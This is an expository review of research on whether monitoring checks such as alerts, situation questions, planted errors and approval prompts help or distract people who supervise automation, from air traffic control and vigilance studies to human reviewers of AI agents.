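# Whether Monitoring Checks Help or Distract People Who Supervise Autonomous Systems

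## Supervisors, situation awareness and the kinds of monitoring check

In supervisory control, a machine does the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when it goes wrong. Supervisors include pilots using autopilot, drivers of partly automated cars, operators in nuclear control rooms and, more recently, people who oversee AI agents. The machine usually gets things right, so the supervisor spends long stretches watching for failures that don't occur, and people are bad at that. To help, designers have added monitoring checks, which are any additions to the job meant to keep the supervisor attentive or test whether they are, such as a chime, a button to press, a camera that tracks the eyes, a question, a fake error or a request for approval. Researchers disagree about whether these checks help supervisors catch failures or distract them from doing so.

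### A controller and a radar screen

The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the standard definition of supervisory control in 1992. Operators, in the words that Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, are "intermittently programming and continuously receiving information from a computer", and the computer itself runs the process. The two adverbs matter. Commands are occasional and watching is constant. In the simulation that Mkrtchyan and colleagues ran, one person supervised four unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the tasks that the person had to carry out filled 2.1% of that time, or about five minutes. (Participants found other things to do with the vehicles and kept busy for 14.6% of it.)

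Air traffic control is a good running example. A controller in charge of a sector of upper airspace might have a dozen aircraft on her radar screen. When she works manually, she keeps a mental picture of the traffic, sends aircraft along efficient routes, checks that pilots follow their instructions and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. She also looks for conflicts, which occur when two aircraft are on course to enter each other's protected zone, extending 5 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) argue in *Situation Awareness Prompts* that when software does all of this, her list of tasks grows by one, because she must also monitor the automation, and she is still responsible for safety.

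Some of this is still in the future. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says the current aids for controllers at its Maastricht centre only detect conflicts, and describes plans for a system that does more. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the European programme for modernising air traffic management, includes a "supervisor" level, at which the controller chooses which aircraft the automation guides and can override it. At the "safeguarder" level above that, the system runs by itself while the controller monitors it.

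The supervisor's primary task is to notice and correct failures of the automation. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) cites a similar description by Lisanne Bainbridge from 1983, in which automation leaves the operator to monitor and to take over. Everything else is judged against this primary task, so a controller who answers every question on a side panel correctly but misses the conflict on the radar screen has failed at her job.

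Attention allocation is how a supervisor divides looking and thinking among displays, vehicles and tasks. Looking is much easier to record than thinking. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had two researchers watch the video of every session and sort each participant's behaviour into directed attention (watching or using the interface), divided attention (watching it while eating, for instance) and distraction. They counted participants as distracted only when they were not in a position to see the screen. A participant who faced the screen but thought about something else was therefore counted as paying attention, and video probably could not have supported a different rule because it does not record thoughts.

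### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces this definition to her 1995 paper in *Human Factors*. For the controller, perception covers the aircraft in her sector and their speeds, headings and altitudes, most of which she can read off the screen. Comprehension means combining these to recognize, for example, that one aircraft has drifted from the course the software gave it. Projection means foreseeing that, if nothing changes, that aircraft will be in conflict with another in four minutes. In *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, Endsley and Rodgers (1994) treat this kind of awareness as the basis of a controller's decisions.

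The levels are less distinct in practice than in the definition. Kim and colleagues wrote questions for each level, and they class "Will this aircraft enter the sector in the next few minutes?" as comprehension, although it is about the future. Readers should therefore check which questions were used when a study reports that a tool improved awareness "at level 3".

A supervisor can have good situation awareness and still perform poorly. An air traffic controller, for example, may understand the traffic perfectly but be too slow or out of practice to separate two aircraft. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan note in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that researchers still debate how closely awareness and performance are related. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of detecting a failure and taking over after a period of watching automation do the work.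 Loss of awareness is only one part of that problem.

### The clock test, vigilance and complacency

The scientific study of long watches began with a problem in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more blips as their watches went on, despite good training and every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He published his clock test, a simplified version of the radar watch, in 1948. People watched a pointer that moved round a clock-like face in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council book on workload, detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session.

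The vigilance decrement is this fall in detection, or slowing of response, the longer people watch. It is among the most dependable findings in the field. Many later experiments found that the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

Mackworth also looked for ways to reduce the decline. According to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or abolished the decline in his subjects, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone call result offers some support for monitoring checks, but the break helped by giving subjects less to do, so it is unclear whether stimulation or rest was responsible for the improvement.

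A radar screen with a dozen moving aircraft is also much more complex than a single pointer on a dial, and the laboratory evidence on complex displays conflicts. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which people watched three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. It also describes experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, in which performance declined slightly or not at all over several hours. People in those experiments still missed many signals, about as many at the start as at the end.

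Complacency is a different weakness. It means checking automation less than its reliability warrants, and a supervisor can be complacent in the first minute of a shift. How often she checks does not by itself show whether she is complacent. If the controller looks closely at one instruction in fifty, that may be sensible with software that almost never errs but reckless with the software in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which worked 82% of the time.

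A hit is a real failure that the watcher reports, a miss is a real failure that the watcher doesn't report, and a false alarm is a report of a failure that isn't there. Suppose the software issues 300 instructions in a shift and four of them are wrong. If the controller challenges five instructions, including three of the wrong ones, she has three hits, one miss and two false alarms. Counting hits alone would be misleading, because a controller who challenged all 300 instructions would score four out of four, but her 296 false alarms would make her challenges useless. A fall in hits is also ambiguous, because the controller may be noticing fewer failures or may only have become more reluctant to report them.

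### Six kinds of check

Some checks demand much more than others. Mkrtchyan and colleagues used an attention alert of four short chimes, which lasted about three seconds including pauses and required no reply. Kim and colleagues showed participants a yes-or-no situation question beside the radar screen every 100 seconds and left it open for 30 seconds, so questions could take up to 30% of the watch. These figures appear in the table below; the other times are rough estimates.

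| Check | What the supervisor must do | What it can detect | Cost in time and in looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alert | Look at the display when a sound or light comes; there is nothing to answer | Nothing, since there is no reply to record | About 3 seconds of chimes; a sound leaves the eyes free |
| Response check | Press a key or pedal, or move a steering wheel, within a time limit | That someone is there and able to react | About a second; the eyes can stay on the traffic if the hand knows the way |
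| Gaze check | Keep eyes or head towards the display, and look back after a warning | Where the eyes or head point | Nothing until a warning comes; a false warning interrupts good watching |
| Situation question | Find the answer on the display and give it | Whether the supervisor knows, or can find, one fact about the present state | Up to 30 seconds; the eyes go back and forth between question and traffic |
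| Planted case | Spot a fake threat or known error and report it | Hits and misses on faults of the planted kind | As long as a real case of that kind would take; the eyes stay on the display, but on a fiction |
| Approval prompt | Verify the system's next step and permit or refuse it | That someone gave or refused permission | A second for a reflex click, minutes for a real examination; the eyes are on one decision and off the rest |

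The times in the last column don't include the resumption lag, which is the time between the end of an interruption and the first useful action on the interrupted task. For a brief check, this lag might well be longer than the check itself.

In the control room, a response check could require the controller to press a key every few minutes to keep an alarm from sounding, which she could do without looking at her screen. A planted case could be a fictional aircraft that software draws on her screen, on a collision course with a real one. ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC marks significant milestone in student air traffic controller training* describes an eye-tracking tool for training at Maastricht that records visual attention and scan patterns. The same equipment would be a gaze check if it were used on live traffic and warned the controller when she looked away for too long.

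Approval prompts are easy to confuse with veto windows, a weaker check in which the system acts unless the operator stops it. The Patriot air defence missile, which Cummings and colleagues discuss, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the missile launches unless the operator vetoes the computer's decision within about 15 seconds. Cummings and colleagues connect the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents of 2003 with the automatic mode, so the incidents are evidence about short veto windows and offer little evidence about whether people examine what they approve.

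Some methods keep a supervisor engaged without using checks. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) concerns automation that changes how much it takes over as demand varies, partly to keep controllers engaged. A controller who is given six aircraft to guide by hand is doing part of the real work rather than an added task.

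### Three aims that people confuse

A manager may install a check to keep the controller alert, or to measure her alertness and so decide whether to send in a relief or slow the traffic down. The manager may also want to make her inspect a particular decision, such as a turn for one aircraft, before it takes effect, regardless of her general alertness. People argue about checks with one of these aims in mind but cite evidence about another.

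The chime may keep her alert and measures nothing. An approval prompt can fail at inspection while the controller is wide awake, if she clicks "yes" without reading. The situation question has changed its purpose over the years. Researchers devised such questions to measure awareness, and Kim and colleagues took them over in order, as they put it, "not to measure" awareness but to engage the controller with the traffic. (They came to doubt that the tool suited live operations, partly because it was distracting.)

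Cummings and colleagues report a worry about using situation questions to measure awareness: people who expect to be asked may change how they behave. If a controller studies the traffic harder because a question is coming, the researcher no longer has a clean measurement of her ordinary awareness. The same effect may be useful to a designer who wants the check to make her study the traffic harder, although the controller may not study the right parts of it.

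### Where the two sides part

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that long periods of watching tire supervisors. One side argues that well-chosen checks keep supervisors attentive enough to catch failures they would otherwise miss. The other argues that checks use up attention the primary task needs, and that a record of passed checks can give false reassurance. The two sides disagree on five points, and evidence can address each of them.

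1. Does added stimulation restore vigilance? A chime may bring the controller's eyes back to the screen, and it is a further question whether she then detects more conflicts, and for how long.
2. Do questions build awareness? Looking up the answer might refresh her picture of the whole sector. It might also fix her on one aircraft while trouble develops between two others.
3. Does passing a check show attention? A key press proves that there is a hand on the key. The sides differ over how much further one may go from there, and over whether a camera on the eyes improves the inference.
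4. Do planted cases sharpen detection of real faults, or do they teach people to recognise planted ones and to report more of everything, false alarms included?
5. Do supervisors examine what they approve? If they do, an approval prompt is a barrier against bad decisions. If they fall into approval fatigue, the habit of granting prompts without examining them, which grows as the prompts repeat, it is a delay with a signature at the end.

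## What supervising automation does to awareness and task switching

Defenders and opponents of monitoring checks agree that a person who watches a machine do a job tends to know less about the state of that job than a person who does it. They also agree that a supervisor of several machines loses time whenever she switches between them. The causes of these losses matter to the dispute because a check that cures sleepiness, for instance, will do little for a supervisor who is wide awake but no longer has any reason to think about the traffic she is monitoring.

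### How watching weakens awareness

In her classic 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge describes how designers automate a task partly because people make mistakes at it, then rely on a person to step in when the machine can't handle a situation. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite her for the related irony that the supervisor's role becomes more important as automation advances.

Supervisors start to lose awareness when software takes over actions they used to perform. An air traffic controller who turns an aircraft herself has to find it on the screen, read its heading and altitude, choose a new heading and check that the pilot complies. She picks up much of her awareness this way without setting out to. When software gives the instruction, she can still look up all of these facts, but she no longer has to.

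A person supervising automation also gets less feedback. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) gives the example of an airliner that crashed at Mont Sainte-Odile in France. The pilots selected the wrong units for the descent, so the aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. Because the selection button showed the unit but the display didn't, a normal look at the display gave them no warning. Pilots flying the same descent by hand would probably have had more chances to notice the error.

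Monitoring also changes how controllers think. To plan a turn, a controller must work out where several aircraft will be in a few minutes, but to monitor someone else's turn, she only needs to compare what she sees with what she remembers as normal. She can do that with a much less detailed picture of the traffic. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley and Rodgers in which controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, by Willems and Truitt, controllers who were only monitoring answered questions about the traffic more slowly and remembered less of it as the load rose. However, controllers watching a recording know that no aircraft depends on them, so low motivation could explain part of the first result.

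As people come to trust automation over time, they look further less often. Gouraud and colleagues cite research on systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Most operators of these systems will never see an error, and they tend to underestimate the chance of one. Several eye-tracking studies in the same review found that people look at the raw information less often when automation handles a task than when they handle it themselves.

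Finally, people's minds wander. Estimates of how much time people spend on thoughts unrelated to what they are doing range from 24% to 60%. Casner and Schooler asked pilots in a flight simulator what they were thinking about during the approach to landing. The pilots' minds wandered more when they had more automation and nothing to do. Automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about other things instead.

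The cascading model of inattention is one theory of how a brief lapse could grow into a serious one. When a supervisor's mind wanders, she takes in less of the scene and understands it less well. The scene then holds her attention less, so her mind wanders further. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that complacency starts this process by leaving her with mental effort to spare, but they concede that mind wandering might instead make her complacent. The order matters for design because reminders that the automation can fail might help if complacency comes first, whereas an interruption might help if mind wandering does.

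People supervising automation can lose awareness without being bored. While the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 were concentrating on a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, their autopilot disengaged. They didn't notice that the aircraft had begun a slow descent, and it crashed in clear weather. More stimulation would not have helped these pilots unless it had directed them to the altitude.

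Incident reports suggest that such failures are common, but how common is unclear. Mosier and colleagues examined reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents that involved suspected over-reliance on automation. Because it covers only those incidents, the percentage doesn't measure how often pilots stop paying attention and nothing happens, or how often they catch a fault in time.

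### What people do when the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's reasoning, helped people with the task and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had while the system worked strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

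Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of that loss was the shift from active to passive processing, though other possible causes include fading vigilance, complacency and poorer feedback. Their conclusion is an inference, because experimenters can vary how much control a person has but cannot directly observe how actively she thinks. If they are right, a chime that gets her to look at the screen again addresses only part of the problem, because she also needs a reason to work something out once she looks.

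Carrying out decisions, as well as making them, may help people recover when automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber gave 30 people a control task and varied how the work was divided between person and computer. People who no longer carried out the task themselves recovered less well when the automation failed.

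*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on complacency. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. For some people, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, and for others that share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

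An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults monitored four gauges, with 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them (87.5%) in the high-reliability condition, leaving two for the person, and nine (56.25%) in the low-reliability condition, leaving seven. The person had ten seconds to notice a malfunction the software had missed and press the key for that gauge. Otherwise, the fault corrected itself and counted as a miss.

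During the first ten minutes, people with constant automation and people with variable automation did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. In all 11 later blocks, people with variable automation caught more. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The experimenters then switched the monitoring software off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant automation improved but never caught up with the other group.

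The most surprising result is that it made no significant difference whether constant reliability was high or low. Someone whose software misses seven malfunctions out of 16 has good reason to watch the gauges. People still watched them poorly, which suggests that they settled into a routine early on and did not adjust it to the evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted something like this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, an attitude that a person forms when first encountering a device and then stops questioning.

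A less damning explanation is that participants neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The experimenters told them that the software would handle the monitoring and to focus on tracking and fuel, but also to watch for malfunctions that the software missed. Instructions alone can't explain why variable automation led to better detection, however, since both groups received the same ones.

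The 1993 paper also includes a condition in which people only monitored. They detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability had no effect on their detection. The failure that Parasuraman and colleagues found therefore came from dividing attention among competing tasks, not from an inability to monitor. This gives some support to the case against checks, because a check is one more competing task. But the result is little evidence about very long watches. Sessions lasted half an hour, and even the most reliable software left a failure to detect every five minutes on average, while a real supervisor may wait months for one.

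People don't fall out of the loop as soon as automation takes over. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the software for ten and then took it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance after the switch back to manual control. These participants knew when they would get the task back, though, whereas a supervisor whose software fails silently must first notice that she is needed.

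### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation comes in degrees. Software can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out, and can do each partly or completely. A display that highlights two converging aircraft has a low degree of automation. Software that recommends a turn has a higher degree, and software that chooses the turn and sends it to the pilot has the highest of the three.

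*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects routine performance, performance when automation fails, workload and situation awareness. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

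The lumberjack effect doesn't mean that less automation is safer. Suppose a modest system fails 20 times a year and its supervisor catches 18 of the failures. A more capable system fails four times, and its supervisor, who has become less familiar with the work, catches two. The detection rate is 50% instead of 90%, but two failures go uncaught with either system. The better choice depends on how much harm each uncaught failure does and how much the more capable system improves performance the rest of the time.

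In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the effect carries over to real work. They had expert operators perform realistic tasks in a simulator that reproduces an entire control room, and did not find the predicted trade-off.

Replying to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning broadened their objection beyond one experiment. They argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't deduce how people will perform in a power plant from experiments on simpler tasks. They would prefer to study complex work directly and build design principles from what they observe. If they are right, adding another 18 laboratory experiments to the meta-analysis would not settle the question.

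Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues responded in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limit what Jamieson and Skraaning can conclude. Failing to find a difference is strong evidence against it only if the experiment could have detected a difference of the expected size. Studies like Jamieson and Skraaning's have trouble meeting that standard because expert operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive.

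Both findings could still be true. In a laboratory task with only a few gauges, automating the monitoring can remove a person's only reason to look at them. Control-room operators whose software takes over one procedure still have to run the rest of the plant, and they may see many of the same temperatures and pressures while doing so. The damage would then depend on how much of the operator's contact with the process the automation removes, which the degree of automation would indicate only roughly. Expertise might also protect people, since an operator who has rehearsed a failure many times needs less awareness to recognise it.

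An experiment could separate these explanations by giving experts and novices the same failure, in a simple task and in a full simulator, at low and high degrees of automation. The experimenters would need to record where people look before the failure and report how large an effect their data can rule out. The lumberjack effect is well supported for laboratory tasks, but without such an experiment it remains uncertain for trained crews.

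Earlier findings on partly automated driving are also mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but others did not. Findings on mental workload conflicted too, with some studies reporting about the same load as in manual driving.

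### One supervisor and several vehicles

A supervisor who has several systems to watch instead of one must also leave the rest unattended while she attends to any one of them. Robot and drone researchers have a simple way to estimate how many systems she can manage.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then needs to get it working well again, including the time she spends rebuilding her picture of what it is doing. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, whose measures Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, take as a starting point, developed this approach. Fan-out (FO) is the largest number of vehicles that one person can keep working:

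FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a search drone can fly by itself for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 12 minutes, which is long enough for six 2-minute interactions, so one supervisor can handle six drones, a fan-out of 10/2 + 1 = 6. When she finishes with the sixth drone, the first one needs attention again.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the drones need help one at a time, in a convenient order, and that the supervisor notices immediately when each one does. It also leaves her no time for anything else.

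Mary Cummings, who ran the Humans and Automation Lab at MIT, and her colleagues extended the formula by adding waiting time (WT), during which a vehicle needs the supervisor but isn't getting what it needs:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle's waiting time has three parts: the time the supervisor takes to decide what to do during an interaction, the time it queues while she is busy with another vehicle, and the time it waits because she has lost awareness of the situation and doesn't realise it needs her. In the last case she may be free to help, so more staff or faster controls would not necessarily shorten the delay.

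If each drone in the example waits 1 minute in the queue and 2 minutes because the supervisor has lost awareness, its total waiting time is 3 minutes. Fan-out falls to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original number. If the supervisor never lost awareness, fan-out would be 10/(2 + 1) + 1 = 4.3, so she could manage a fourth drone.

By the same rough arithmetic, a monitoring check is worthwhile only if it removes more waiting than it causes. Suppose a check adds half a minute of queueing per cycle because a drone waits while the supervisor answers the check. If it also cuts the waiting from lost awareness from 2 minutes to 1, total waiting falls to 2.5 minutes and fan-out rises slightly to 3.2. If it does nothing for awareness, total waiting rises to 3.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 2.8, which in practice means two drones.

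The formula is less useful for planning than it looks because time in the queue depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. A designer therefore has to measure queueing in a simulation or find it by trial and error. The formula also treats an unnoticed problem only as lost time, which suits a search drone that hovers until someone helps it but not an aircraft that keeps flying towards another one.

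The formula also leaves out boredom. It implies that a supervisor with fewer vehicles than her fan-out has time to spare and should find the work easy. Pina and colleagues note that people's cognitive limits are often the main bottleneck in such teams. They also admit that their laboratory had done too little to measure how operators divide their attention.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

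Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at MIT, studied supervisors who had little to do. Thirty people, aged 19 to 32, each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets mostly by themselves. The supervisors had to identify the targets, approve any missile launch and review new schedules proposed by the software, which prompted them every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. There were only four targets, and a new one became available to find each hour.

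Three people sat in the room at a time, each with a separate mission. They had a spare screen with internet access, magazines, snacks, their own phones and books, and one another's company. Hart filmed them and sorted their time into directed, divided and distracted attention. She paid each of them $125 and offered a $250 gift card for the best performance.

The work required to supervise four vehicles filled only 1.87% of the four hours, or about four and a half minutes. At that workload, one person could supervise more than 200 vehicles according to the basic fan-out formula. Yet participants were distracted 44% of the time, and spent 34% in directed attention and 22% in divided attention. Directed attention declined from the first hour to the third and then levelled off.

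People also made work for themselves by creating extra searches and reviewing schedules when nobody had asked them to. They were busy for 11.4% of the session, about six times as much as the mission required. Hart interprets this as a craving for at least a moderate level of work. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, people whom the software prompted every two minutes also tended to review schedules more often than it asked.

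The three prompting schedules made no measurable difference to how busy people were overall, but the experiment was a weak test of whether the frequency of prompts matters. Hart had intended the schedules to keep people busy for 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. The required work actually took 2.41%, 1.69% and 1.58%, so the busiest group had about two minutes more to do in four hours than the least busy one. Differences between individuals would have hidden an effect that small.

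More directed attention was associated with better performance at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The eight best performers reached their scores in very different ways. Hart's scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 8 (worst).

| Rank | Score | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
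| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke and watched her screen for three quarters of the session. The man who came second spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant. Later accounts differ on how distracted he was. Mkrtchyan and colleagues give about 45%, against 10% for the winner, but Hart gives 45% as the runner-up's directed attention, so they probably swapped two of the runner-up's figures. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), which appears to report the same experiment, gives his distraction as almost one third and his performance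 as only 1% below the winner's.

His method was to keep looking back at his mission, which he did about 42 times an hour during the argument, or once every 86 seconds on average. The woman he was arguing with stopped talking whenever he turned away. She used those pauses to look at a project on her laptop, and she was not among the top eight. His regular switching later inspired the MIT experiment with chimes, in which Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to prompt the same habit in other people.

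Hart's results support the claim that some people can be distracted for long periods and still do well. MIT News went further than this, reporting that operators performed better "with a little distraction". But Hart had no group without distractions to compare them with, and participants who paid more attention tended to score better. The top eight performers were distracted for 41% of the time on average, almost the same as the 44% for all participants.

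Cummings and colleagues found that reaction times to system-generated events generally decreased over the four hours, even as directed attention declined. A vigilance decrement would normally slow responses, but participants may have become quicker at handling the events with practice. Events that come with a prompt are also easier to catch than silent failures.

Participants in Hart's study received occasional questions about the mission in a chat box. Those who were busier with the vehicles did better at finding and destroying targets but answered the questions less accurately (a correlation of −0.50). A manager who judged participants by their answers would have tended to mistake the better performers for poor supervisors. The busier participants may have been concentrating on the vehicles and treated the chat box as an interruption, but a correlation in 30 people can't establish that.

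Distraction doesn't always do harm, but this mission left plenty of room for delay. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and the operator's job was mainly to improve on what the software was already doing, with no sudden breakdown to detect. If a target appeared just after the second-placed man looked away, an 86-second delay made little difference. An air traffic controller who looked at her screen equally often would still have about two and a half minutes to deal with a conflict that was four minutes away when it first became visible. A car at motorway speed travels more than two and a half kilometres in 86 seconds, and its driver may need to react within the first two seconds.

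## The case that checks keep supervisors attentive

The runner-up in Hart's experiment kept looking back at his mission without anyone reminding him. Supporters of monitoring checks doubt that most supervisors can keep up such a habit for hours, so they want designers to build reminders into the work. Their case has five premises:

1. Supervisors lapse because watching gives them too little stimulation, and a brief demand restores their attention.
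2. A check about the state of the system makes them scan it and refresh a mental picture that would otherwise fade.
3. A lapse stays invisible until a failure exposes it, so without checks nobody knows whether anyone is really overseeing the system.
4. People who expect a test watch more closely.
5. A well-designed check restores more attention than it uses.

A supporter can give up any one of the first four arguments and keep the others. All four depend on the fifth, though the third depends on it least, because a manager might accept some distraction in return for knowing whether anyone is watching.

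### Too little to do

The first argument comes from underload accounts of vigilance, in which lapses result from too little demand rather than too much. One is the mindlessness theory, which *The absent mind* (Manly, Robertson and colleagues, 1999) explains using schemas, or well-learned routines. Something in a person's surroundings triggers a schema, and when several compete, the most strongly activated one controls what she does. The paper's example of a schema producing the wrong action is a Brighton defender who failed to stop a Manchester United goal in a cup final, then raised his arms to celebrate with the scorer.

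On a long watch, little happens to activate the schema for watching. As its activation falls, another schema, such as the one for planning dinner, can take over. The supervisor can prevent this only by deliberately keeping her mind on the task, which is hard to do for long without outside help of the kind a check would provide.

Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997) studied such lapses in *‘Oops!’* with a task in which people press a key for every digit except one, which comes up about one time in ten. Pressing soon becomes automatic. People tended to speed up just before they wrongly pressed for the rare digit, which suggests they had stopped thinking about their responses. When Manly and colleagues made the rare digit common and divided the task into short blocks with rests, people made far fewer errors. That experiment changed two things at once, but after two more, the researchers concluded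 that errors depend heavily on how long people must keep attending to their own actions.

The closest evidence on attention alerts comes from *An electronic knot in the handkerchief* (Manly, Heutink and colleagues, 2004). Seven stroke patients who had trouble sustaining attention did a task involving a rare digit, with and without occasional tones. The tones didn't indicate when the digit would appear, but the patients had learned to associate the tones with their goal and were more accurate when they heard them. The researchers suggest that the brief pause after each tone interrupted automatic responding. The study was small, and its task required constant action, unlike most supervision. An air traffic controller watching reliable software, for example, may do nothing for an hour.

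Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras proposed a second underload account, goal habituation, in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011). People soon stop noticing the feel of clothes on their skin because it doesn't change, and Lleras reasoned that a goal held constantly in mind might fade in the same way. If so, people miss signals late in a watch because the goal has faded, not because they have run out of attention, and briefly leaving the task should restore the goal.

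The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes the experiment. Ariga and Lleras divided 84 people into four groups, all of which did a repetitive computer task for 50 minutes:

- One group did only the main task.
- A second group memorised four digits and had to respond if one appeared, which happened twice.
- A third group memorised the digits and had the same instructions, but none appeared.
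- A fourth group saw the digits but had orders to ignore them.

Performance declined over the session in every group except the second, whose members switched to the other task and back. Without that switch, seeing or remembering the digits did not prevent the decline.

The two theories therefore imply different checks. If mindlessness is the problem, a chime may be enough, as long as the controller associates it with her job. If goal habituation is the problem, a chime she can ignore should do little, and she needs a task that briefly takes her away from the traffic. A question about the traffic might even work less well than an irrelevant one because it keeps her on the same goal.

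Both theories predict that supervisors who get brief checks will detect more real failures than those who don't, and that the gap will widen as the watch goes on. If supervisors respond promptly to the checks but miss as many failures as those without them, the argument is wrong. Resource theory, which Grier (2003) contrasts with mindlessness, predicts nearly the opposite because it holds that prolonged effort drains a limited capacity.

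### Refreshing the picture

The second argument applies to questions about the system. For example, to say which aircraft will leave her sector next, a controller has to find several aircraft, compare their positions and speeds, and work out where they are going. If Endsley and Kiris are right, this is the active thinking that passive supervisors lack. Kim and colleagues designed their air traffic prompts to encourage it.

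*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who oversee AI agents. It argues that using agents wears down the skills and awareness that oversight needs, and that developers should counter this with "strategic friction", which makes users think before or while an agent acts. A user might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor her judgement. The system could let her choose whether to see the agent's output at all, or ask her at a high-stakes moment what evidence would change her mind. It could also require her to verify the action before a consequential step, perhaps by choosing among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one.

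Only some of these forms of friction make the user inspect the agent's work. Someone asked which aircraft will leave the sector next has to look at the screen, but a user asked what would change her mind might give a sensible answer without opening any files. Recording her own decision first makes her think about the problem, but not necessarily about what the agent has done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that uses earlier research to give reasons to expect these measures to work, but it reports no new experiment showing that they do.

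If questions refresh supervisors' understanding of the whole system, those who answer them should know more about parts that no question mentioned and recover better from failures that no question pointed towards. If they improve only on the facts they had to look up, they have learned little beyond those facts.

### Lapses that nobody sees

If the controller's software makes no mistakes during a shift, the record of the shift looks the same whether she studies every instruction or daydreams. Even occasional failures reveal little. If the software fails four times a year and she has an even chance of catching each failure, she will catch all four about one year in 16. A planted error every week would probably reveal within two months that she misses errors, if she treats planted errors like real ones.

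Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for signs of lapses in how people review an agent's work. Reviewers may spend less time on reviews while approving at the same rate, take no longer over complex work than simple work, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a rotation to other work or retraining.

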